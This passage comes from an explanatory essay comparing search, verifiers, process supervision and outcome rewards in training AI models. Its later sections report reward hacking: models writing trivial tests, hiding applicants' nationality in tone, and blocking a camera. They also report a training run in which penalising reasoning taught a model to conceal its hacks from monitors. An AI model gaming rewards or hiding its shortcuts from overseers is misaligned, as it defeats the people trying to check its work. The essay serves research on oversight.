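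When some tasks are much harder than others, the formula overestimates how many the model will solve. Suppose the model succeeds in 10% of attempts at half of its tasks and never succeeds at the rest. Its average is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each task solve only about half of them, and further attempts add almost nothing.

Choosing among independent attempts also can't take a model very far from what it imitates. Best-of-$n$ can only choose an answer that one of the attempts produced, so it makes any particular answer at most $n$ times as likely. By contrast, in the earlier example of a model that copies its own successes, the odds of using the better method tripled with every round, so ten rounds would multiply them by about 59,000.

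*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from GitHub projects, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts were enough for the DeepSeek model to solve more problems than GPT-4o solved in one (29.6% against 24%), at a cost of $11 for the whole benchmark instead of $39.

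DeepSeek had already used reinforcement to train that model, so the result is weak evidence about models trained only by imitation. Brown and colleagues also tested models that had only been pretrained. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% with the same increase in attempts. The Pythia figure probably includes many lucky guesses, since MATH answers are short and only the final answer counted. No Pythia model of any size solved a single programming problem in 10,000 attempts, although Brown and colleagues suspect this was because the models had seen little code.

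### Why checking is the tighter limit

Coverage equals accuracy only if the verifier is perfect. Suppose instead that a test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and that the model is right 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and pass. Of the 950 wrong ones, about 48 also pass. About half of the accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. With 50 attempts, the company will almost certainly find an answer that passes, but that answer will be right 51% of the time, compared with the 92% success rate a perfect verifier would give.

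If $f$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

Extra attempts can make up for a weak proposer, but not for a weak verifier. If $p$ falls to 2.5%, a company with a perfect verifier can still have a 92% chance of finding a right answer by making 100 attempts instead of 50. But the share of accepted answers that are right does not depend on the number of attempts, $k$. To raise that share from 51% to 91% at the original $p$, the company would need a test that passes only 0.5% of wrong answers. Harder tasks need even better tests. When one attempt in a thousand is right, a test that passes one wrong answer in a thousand still leaves about half of the accepted answers wrong.

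Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this limit in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They let models retry short programming exercises until a program passed the standard tests, then ran much more thorough hidden tests on it. Programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models ranged from Code Llama to GPT-4o and their training differed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement.

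When they also counted the harm done by accepting a buggy program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. This is because the problems that still lack a passing program after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, where the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong. If the model was weak and a bug did more harm than a working program did good, the best number of attempts could be zero.

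Using a stronger model to propose answers doesn't remove the problem. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a wrong answer is more likely to get past a fixed check if it comes from a stronger model. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding if strong models make fewer but more plausible mistakes. The company would then have to remeasure its test's error rate each time it changed the model.

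Many tasks have no automatic test. Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes on MATH: taking the most frequent answer and taking the answer that a reward model scored highest. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained partly by reinforcement on human preferences. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods could not reliably pick out the correct answers, and a majority vote cannot do so when the correct answer appears only once in a thousand attempts.

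Adding more AI judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose a wrong answer contains a flaw that each judge overlooks 70% of the time. A single judge then accepts the answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of three judges accepts it 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine accepts it 90% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns of this effect when judges share blind spots.

### A direct comparison with reinforcement

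The best early test of run-time search against reinforcement was OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which taught GPT-3 to answer questions by using a text-based web browser and citing what it found. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model first imitated about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The researchers also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model.

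Reinforcement then trained the imitator to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Alternatively, the imitator got no further training but answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked the best answer. Compared with the plain imitator's answers, people preferred the reinforced model's 58% of the time and the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. Doing both was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

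The proposer was trained without reinforcement, so this result supports the case for search. The best-of-64 answers beat those of the human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why search did better than reinforcement. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites and judge them with hindsight. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitators and best-of-$n$, so it may have been easier to exploit through reinforcement than through search. Reinforcement also makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves search less to choose from and may explain why the gains from the two methods did not add together.

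But OpenAI had trained the reward model on people's judgements of finished answers, so it still had to collect judgements of outcomes. It used them to select answers rather than to train the model that wrote them. Each attempt also took at most 100 browsing actions and changed nothing on the web, so making 64 attempts was far more practical than it would be for the billing project.

### Looking ahead one move at a time

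Best-of-$n$ is wasteful on long tasks because it discards an entire attempt for one bad step. In the earlier 1,000-step task with 99% reliability per step, only one attempt in 23,000 succeeds, so the model takes about 23 million steps for each success. If the company can tell after every 100 steps whether the work is still sound, it can keep a good stretch and retry a bad one. Each stretch succeeds 37% of the time and needs 2.7 tries on average, so the whole task takes about 2,700 steps.

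Tree search uses this advantage. A policy proposes several next moves from the current position. The program follows each for some distance, estimates how promising the resulting position is, and returns to the better branches more often. After many visits, it makes the move that came out best and starts again from the new position.

In AlphaGo, one network proposed moves and a value network estimated who would win. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) reports that without any lookahead search, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games. With search, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0.

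In that version, the network that proposed moves had learned only by imitation. It worked better inside the search than the reinforced network did, presumably because human players consider a wider variety of good moves. But AlphaGo relied on outcomes to judge moves, because its value network had learned from the results of games the reinforced network played.

Search mattered just as much for AlphaGo Zero, even though its network was trained by reinforcement learning. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the full program and only 3,055 for the same network without search. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

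Go suits tree search unusually well. A program can simulate any move perfectly and undo it, and the value network can learn from millions of finished games. A half-finished billing system is much harder to evaluate than a Go position. DeepSeek tried tree search with a language model and gave it up, partly because it could not train a good enough value network.

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move simultaneously, presents another difficulty. The best move depends on what the other players will do, and a program that plans without regard to human habits predicts them badly. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a planning method that Meta later developed for its Diplomacy player, Cicero. The planner maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from an imitation-trained policy $\tau$. For moves $a$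 with fixed estimated values $u(a)$, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(a)\propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but the planner estimates that B is worth 0.2 more. It then chooses B 12% of the time at $\lambda=1$, 45% at $\lambda=0.1$, and almost always at $\lambda=0.01$.

In the experiments, the imitator proposed up to 30 likely actions for each player, and the planner looked one turn ahead. At $\lambda=0.1$, the planner predicted human moves as accurately as the imitator did and scored much higher in play. The gain came from adding search to imitation, but the baseline was weak. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that imitators often play worse than the people they copy. Cicero, which ranked in the top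 10% of regular participants in an online league in 2022, combined this kind of planning with reinforcement through self-play. Its conversation came from a language model trained on human games.

### Evolutionary search

In evolutionary search, later attempts build on earlier ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that scores any candidate. The system shows a language model an earlier program from its database, along with other good programs and their scores, and the model proposes changes. The system runs the altered program, usually on small tests first, and adds it to the database with its scores. The database keeps some variety as well as the highest scorers, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

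AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best comparable method had needed 49. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known constructions in about a fifth and matched them in about three quarters. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google preferred this rule to one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read it.

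These results go beyond anything people had demonstrated, and the language model's weights stayed fixed. But the models proposing programs were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, which Google had already trained with reinforcement learning. Performance fell when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, so the quality of the model mattered. It also fell when every attempt started from the original program.

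An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, is better evidence for search with an imitator, because its proposer was a fairly small model trained only on code. FunSearch still found a record-sized "cap set", a collection of points with no three in a line. It needed millions of proposals where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) notes that only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs found the result. So an imitator with an exact verifier can make a new discovery, at least on a problem whose solution fits in a short program.

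The method soon became much cheaper. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a loop of about 400 lines of code broke ten records for packing circles, using $27.72 of calls to Claude Fable 5.1, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. *AgentDiscover* (2026) replaces most of the fixed loop with an agent that decides how to search, and a verifier scores its results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports uses in chip design, databases and DNA sequencing, where one kind of error fell by 30%.

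All of these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate, and designing a good score can take more human effort than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. For the billing project, a count of wrong invoices would be easy to calculate but wouldn't show whether other people could maintain the software.

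### What search costs on long work

With outcome rewards, a company judges many attempts during training, but with search it must do so every time someone uses the model. Suppose one attempt at a billing project costs $500 and the company needs 50 attempts for a 92% chance of success. Search then adds $24,500 to the cost of each project. If $10 million of reinforcement learning would give the same success rate in one attempt, the training would pay for itself after about 410 projects. A developer with many customers would reach that number quickly, but search would cost less for a laboratory with one unusual problem.

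A search that takes a lot of computation is easier to justify when its result can be reused. Google can search for a better scheduling rule once and use it millions of times. In much of the work that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, AlphaEvolve's language model writes a program that does the searching, and ordinary computers can then run that program with less computation than the model needs. Most billing projects, by contrast, produce software for one company.

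Long attempts can also affect the world before anyone chooses between them. A company can give each of 50 copies of a model its own duplicate of a database, but if each copy emails customers to ask about their contracts, the company cannot undo the 49 rejected sets of emails. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a convincing reference, and that reinforcement would then encourage this behavior. Best-of-64 could also select an answer that relied on such an edit, and edits made in the 63 rejected attempts would remain online. WebGPT avoided this because its browser could only search and follow links.

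Reinforcement also has trouble when results are hard to verify, since a model trained against a faulty test learns to pass that test. But training can use judgements that arrive too late for search. The company can't run 50 versions of the billing software for a year to see which one keeps customers content, but it can use last year's results to train a model for this year's projects. It could also train a reward model on those results and use it to choose between new attempts, as in WebGPT, but the selection would be only as good as the reward model's predictions.

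### Why developers train on what search finds

A search produces a set of attempts and their scores, which is the data reinforcement needs. *PACEvolve++* (2026) gives this as a reason researchers have begun to add training to evolutionary search. If a developer trains a model to imitate the winning attempts, the trained model can often produce similar work in one attempt. This is distillation through the filtered imitation described earlier.

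The new model can then propose better candidates for the next search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* explains that AlphaGo Zero kept improving this way. Novikov and colleagues called distilling AlphaEvolve's gains into future Gemini models a natural next step.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues measured what training adds to search on a single problem. They used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement before release. The task was to write a fast program for an operation used in predicting protein structures, and faster programs earned higher rewards. Each version they tested made 25,600 attempts. The fastest human program took 1,371 microseconds.

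| Training during the search | Attempts build on earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| For average reward | No | 5,329 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| For average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| For the best results | Yes | 1,203 |

Training for average reward made little difference, whether or not attempts built on earlier solutions. Building on them helped far more. The search beat the human program only when attempts built on earlier solutions and the training objective gave most of the weight to exceptional attempts. That objective suits discovery, where one excellent program is worth more than many fairly good ones.

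The advantage of training varied between problems. For a bound in number theory first studied by Paul Erdős, taking the best of 25,600 samples without training improved on AlphaEvolve's result, and training improved it a little further. On another mathematical problem, a later version of AlphaEvolve kept the record. Each run with training cost about $500, so training was practical for a single valuable problem. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the cost of adaptation by training only a small model that suggests ideas, while a stronger model with fixed weights carries them out.

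The method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues works only where the score can improve gradually, as running time does. If the only score is pass or fail and no attempt passes, the search has no better solution to build on.

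## Could people rating each step have replaced outcome rewards?

When people rate each step, a model can learn from a project it never finishes. On the billing project, an engineer could approve a sensible plan for moving the old invoices, and mark down a careless change to the tax rules, weeks before anyone could count wrong invoices. Unlike outcome rewards, such ratings would let the model learn something even when all its attempts fail, and would remove the need to work out which of thousands of actions had caused the result. It is less clear that ratings could make a model better than the people who give them.

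### Three proposals with one name

Researchers have used the term "process supervision" for three proposals. One is to mark each line of a model's reasoning right or wrong. The marks can train a separate model that checks solutions, or they can reward the model that writes them. In the second case, the developer may still add up the marks over the whole attempt, so a poor step can raise the model's total reward if it leads to high marks later.

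In August 2022, Karnofsky used "process-based" differently, to describe a system whose reward depends on whether people approve of its plans, and rarely or never on what the plans achieve. He connected this with legibility. In his solar-panel story, a legible model would explain the principles of its design well enough for a team of engineers to work out the rest and build the panel themselves. Karnofsky credited the idea mainly to Christiano, who had proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014.

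Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought proposed in April 2022 that developers split long tasks into short ones that people understand, then supervise each short task directly. A developer could combine all three ideas, but evidence for one may not support the others. Even if a model can spot wrong lines of algebra, engineers may not be able to recognise a good month-long plan, and a month of engineering may not divide into half-hour pieces.

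### Marking steps in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison on a language task. They worked at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school math word problems. One version of the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which they counted as process supervision because the solutions show every step. Another version was given only five worked examples and then learned from its own correct solutions, as in STaR.

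When each version answered by majority vote over 96 attempts, the imitation-trained version got 22.3% of the problems wrong and the outcome-trained version got 23.5% wrong. The gap was larger when people checked the reasoning in solutions with the right final answer. They found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of the imitation-trained version's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-trained version's. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained version correctly answered 12, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

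Uesato and colleagues then asked people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were right. To train the imitator with step ratings, they generated 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one the first reward model scored highest, and continued from there. They then trained the imitator to imitate the resulting solutions.

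| Further training of the imitator | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, best chosen from 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| On correct final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| On a reward model that learned from final answers | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| On a reward model that learned from step ratings | 34.4% | 12.9% |

Training on people's step ratings did about as well as training on final answers, and slightly worse than training with a reward model that had learned from final answers. It didn't produce sounder reasoning than training with that reward model either. Faulty steps appeared in 3.8% of correct answers with the step ratings and 3.4% with the reward model, a difference well within the noise.

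The reward model trained on final answers had evidently also learned something about judging individual steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model can learn to recognise a sound step more easily than work out the answer. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

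Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-level problems. The solutions came from a model based on GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning. The team's reward model estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these estimates to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, but if one of those steps is at 30% instead, the score falls to 25%.

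A reward model trained on people's ratings of each step chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems by picking the highest-scoring of many attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts its advantage over a reward model trained on final answers at about 8%. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts each, the step-trained model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds learned from the same ones. They used their best step-rating model in place of human raters, and training on step ratings again gave better results.

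However, Uesato and colleagues trained the model that solves the problems, while Lightman and colleagues trained only the verifier, the model that chooses among the solver's answers. This difference is easy to miss because OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the Lightman work as rewarding each correct step. The 78.2% came from run-time search with a better verifier, so it gives no direct evidence that a solver trained on step ratings would beat one trained on outcomes.

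Lightman and colleagues thought that scale could reconcile their findings with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had fewer than 10,000 step labels. In Lightman's data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and larger numbers of step labels worked better. Their explanation is plausible, but neither group trained a solver on hundreds of thousands of human step ratings.

In both experiments the raters also had help that they would lack on work beyond human ability. Uesato and colleagues gave them a correct solution to compare with, and Lightman and colleagues gave them the final answer.

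### Step labels that come from outcomes

Human step labels are expensive, and researchers soon began generating step labels automatically. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four systems that did so, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. In the usual method, a model finishes the solution many times from a given line, and the share of correct answers becomes that line's label. If 12 of 16 completions succeed from one line and only 2 of 16 from the next, the second line probably contains a mistake.

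These labels rate individual steps, but they are derived from final answers. They resemble the value functions of older reinforcement learning. Their success would show that outcomes can supply detailed feedback, not that human judgement can replace outcomes.

DeepSeek tried a step-level reward model and abandoned it, but work on checking steps continued. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checker with 4 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning about each solution. It was trained on 3,200 solutions labelled only for outcome. On a test of finding the faulty step in mathematical reasoning, it scored 85.2 out of 100, ahead of a specialised checker with 72 billion parameters, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, but behind OpenAI's o1-mini. This fits what Uesato and colleagues had noticed four years earlier, that training a good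 step checker for mathematics may not require people to rate steps.

Outside mathematics, the quality of the steps is a less reliable guide to the result. A patient can die despite careful treatment, and a confused programmer can still write software that works. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether models that learned to judge steps in mathematics can find errors in medicine, law or biology, where people often disagree about what counts as an error.

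### Work whose results arrive too late

Ought was most interested in tasks where nobody can collect outcomes at all. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of somebody who wants to know whether to take iron supplements. A single reader's experience would reveal little, and a developer cannot wait decades to learn which of a model's recommendations were right. But people know roughly how to review the evidence:

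1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron, the hoped-for benefit, and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for studies that might answer it.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question, whether its participants resemble the reader, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low.
4. Discard the studies that fail, and summarise what the others found.
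5. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Stuhlmüller and Byun called this "far from a great process", but each part is short enough for a person to demonstrate or assess. A developer could train a model on thousands of judgements about whether a trial was randomised, without finding out whether anyone's health improved. The model could also learn to divide new questions into parts, since that is itself a short task people can supervise.

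They proposed the same approach for long-range forecasts, government policy and theoretical research, where results are expensive or impossible to obtain. They compared this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although they had never seen an identical telescope succeed.

This is a good argument for step ratings where the alternative is no training signal. It is weaker where outcomes exist, as on the billing project, and Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves expected developers to be drawn towards outcome rewards. Step ratings also need people who already know what good work looks like. Telescope engineers could rely on years of tests of the individual parts. Medical researchers came to prefer randomised trials partly because weaker studies had misled them before. Both groups had learned from earlier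 outcomes which process to approve, and nobody has learned that yet for a new kind of work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also described mixtures of the two approaches. For example, a model that advises a business could imitate decisions that looked good to people in advance, and use predictions of long-term results only to choose between options that looked about equally good.

### Can raters teach a model more than they know?

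A rater can often recognise a step that is better than any she would have thought of. Suppose an engineer succeeds at half of her billing projects. Each project involves four design decisions, and she makes the better choice half the time. A good choice adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success and a bad one subtracts 5. If she can tell which option is better once she sees both, a model that follows her ratings will get all four decisions right and succeed 70% of the time.

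Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proved a general version. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected final result if the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the expert does all the remaining work. If the expert's ratings equal $Q$, and in every situation the model picks

$$\arg\max_a Q(s,a),$$

then the model does at least as well as the expert. A perfect imitator only equals her. This supports Christiano's view that reinforcement on approval may compete with other methods better than imitation does. The guarantee assumes accurate ratings, though, and an engineer's opinion about week one of a month-long project may be a poor guide to how it will end.

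Even accurate ratings of this kind can miss a good strategy. Suppose an unusual database design lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40% if the engineer finishes the job in her normal way, but raises it to 90% if it is combined with an unusual way of processing invoices. She correctly rates the design as a mistake for someone who works as she does, and training discourages it. With an outcome-based reward, the model could learn the combination after trying it a few times, even if she never understood it.

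AlphaGo's Move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, is the standard real example of a good step that human raters would have marked down. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. A system trained on their ratings of individual moves would have learned to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for approval-based training to find such a move.

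They also proved that approval can lead to the best policy if the ratings reflect how a perfect worker would continue from each position. But nobody could supply such ratings for Go, let alone for a month of engineering. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about chip design. A developer can measure a layout's area and power consumption and base the reward on them, but rating the steps that produced it takes detailed expert knowledge.

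So training on people's ratings can make a model perform better than people do, but only where people can recognize a good step before seeing its result. If the engineers in the earlier example disliked method B, their ratings would train the model not to use it, even though it works better.

### Byrnes's objections and the replies

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) agreed that Karnofsky's proposal would avoid rewarding a model for gaining money or influence in the real world. But he expected it to limit the model's abilities so much that he doubted such a system could get anything significant done.

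Byrnes asked readers to imagine an employee who is convinced, each time she finishes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send. Her boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. She cares about the email's effects only to the extent that her boss would foresee them. Ordinary employees, even lazy ones, know that they will have to live with the consequences next week. Byrnes thought people underestimated how strange it would be to work without that knowledge.

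Byrnes illustrates the practical difficulty with a model that is designing an airplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but an auditor would need to know metallurgy, aerospace engineering and the state of the design to see why. To move the project forward, she must be able to pick the question out from a thousand or a million similar proposals that would achieve nothing, not just find it reasonable. In the extreme case, she would have to redo much of the project herself. Byrnes expected particular trouble with steps meant to find something out, because much of that work is hard to explain to an outsider.

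Lightman and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they began collecting labels for solutions to mathematics problems that fit on a page. People rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had marked as good or acceptable. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made very little progress.

Good audits could also take a long time. If a billing project has 2,000 steps worth reviewing and each review takes an hour, rating one attempt takes 2,000 hours, more than twelve times as long as the project. Auditing a random 1% of the steps would reduce this to 20 hours, but reviewers would still need enough context to make each audit useful.

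Farquhar and colleagues answer that people can usually evaluate a plan more easily than they can produce and execute it. They add that the model could explain why it proposes each step, and that the developer could put far more effort into ratings during training than would be practical later, for instance by commissioning a research team. Byrnes had also considered explanations, but expected them to turn gradually into manipulation wherever the auditor couldn't check them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that explanations make it easier for a model to earn a high rating for a bad step.

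The unlucky employee is also a less convincing analogy for a language model. A model that has learned to predict human text can already write a coherent paragraph, although training rewarded it one token at a time. Similarly, a model that imitates engineers may keep working towards finished software even if people later rate its steps one at a time. Byrnes assumed that powerful AI would get most of its ability from a kind of reinforcement learning that he thinks resembles learning in the human brain, and he said that readers with different expectations might reach a different conclusion. He also allowed that step ratings might do no harm to the systems of 2023, or might even help them.

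### What MONA prevented, and at what cost

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval-based training with a method they call "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for every later reward that it helps to bring about. MONA trains the action at step $i$ to increase only

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A},$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is any immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is a supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The supervisor thinks ahead, but training never passes back what actually happened.

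In the MONA programming experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote a program. An AI judge scored the tests, and the program's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then a poor program that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better programs, because it was no longer rewarded for making the tests easy.

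In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to approve each loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It summarised the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as high as possible without that knowledge, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference.

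The third experiment used an agent in a simple simulated grid instead of a language model. The agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected the block going in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so that it could collect two rewards. The MONA agent pushed in a single block, as intended.

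In all three experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning had the same step ratings as MONA and still produced the reward hacking. Rating steps was therefore not enough, and the developer also had to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for a loan summary on how a fixed copy of the model would decide after reading it, because approval then depended on results again.

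Training with approval lowered the measured reward, but in the loan and camera tasks the researchers didn't want the model to earn the missing reward, and in programming the real quality of the work improved. These tasks could hardly have shown the drawback that Byrnes feared, because Farquhar and colleagues had designed them to contain a trick that earned unwanted reward, and none contained a surprising strategy that was also good. The language-model tasks also had only two steps. On the grid, where the researchers could make the approval less accurate, an agent trained with noisy approval needed credit from several later steps before it performed well, and using that credit restores some of the incentive to exploit the trick.

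MONA doesn't prevent a trick that fits into one step, such as a program that checks for the expected test cases and prints their answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, but they thought it might be worth its drawbacks for much stronger systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

### AI judges with written criteria

Few developers could afford expert ratings of every step, so AI models often do the judging. In the programming experiment in *MONA*, for example, the judge was another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash with written criteria. It had to work out each test's correct output, then give one point if the test's input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and zero otherwise. The average of these scores was the main part of the reward for writing tests.

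The researchers had deliberately left coverage of the whole problem out of the judge's criteria, so the judge could apply them perfectly and still reward a useless set of tests. For example, one problem asks for a program that reports whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. Ten correct tests that all use such triangles would get full marks, but a program that always answers "true" would pass every one.

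Written criteria are attractive for work without a checkable answer because a judge can use them to assess qualities that no program can calculate. For a literature review on whether iron supplements help, the criteria might include whether the model searched widely, reported conflicting studies and explained why it excluded others. If the judge scores the finished review, the score is an outcome-based reward, but it still depends on how sound the review looks, not on whether the supplements help. If the judge scores each decision to exclude a study, the scoring is process supervision. In both cases, the model can learn to exploit whatever the criteria leave out.

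A better-informed judge can create a different problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a supervisor who uses a prediction market to rate the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden signals of nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The supervisor would then approve the summaries without knowing that she was rewarding those signals. The judge needs to assess whether people would want the step, which is harder than predicting whether it will lead to a high reward.

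### When a penalty hides the shortcut

A judge can also do harm by scoring the wrong part of a model's output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

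If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. So the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. The cause is less clear in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that it favoured mentions of nationality, but the model still left them out, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject.

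Penalising visible reasoning is different from judging steps well. Suppose a model gets 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest work passes 40% of the time, while the shortcut always passes. Honest work then earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.5, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1, so training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If a reviewer recognised the shortcut in the program itself and gave it zero, honest work would score best, whatever the model had written in its reasoning.

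Marking a line of algebra is closer to this second kind of judgement, because the line is part of the solution. But Uesato and colleagues warn that even there, the written steps may not match how the network reached its answer. On the billing project, a model might store last year's invoice totals in the program so that the program passes the company's test. Penalising the word "hard-code" in the model's notes would teach it to use other words. To judge the step, a reviewer has to read the changed code and understand why the totals are there.

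## Why were developers expected to reward outcomes, and did they?

According to the 2022 forecasts, commercial incentives would push developers to reward results, although they could have stopped at better imitation, run-time search or ratings of each step. The largest gains from AI were expected to come from research, engineering and management, where projects last for weeks or years and buyers care whether they succeed.

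The billing company wants correct invoices, not 160 hours of plausible engineering, but it pays for the model's output whether or not the software works. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the price of xAI's Grok 4 as $15 per million output tokens. Still, customers who can switch will compare models by what they get done, so developers have a reason to train for results.

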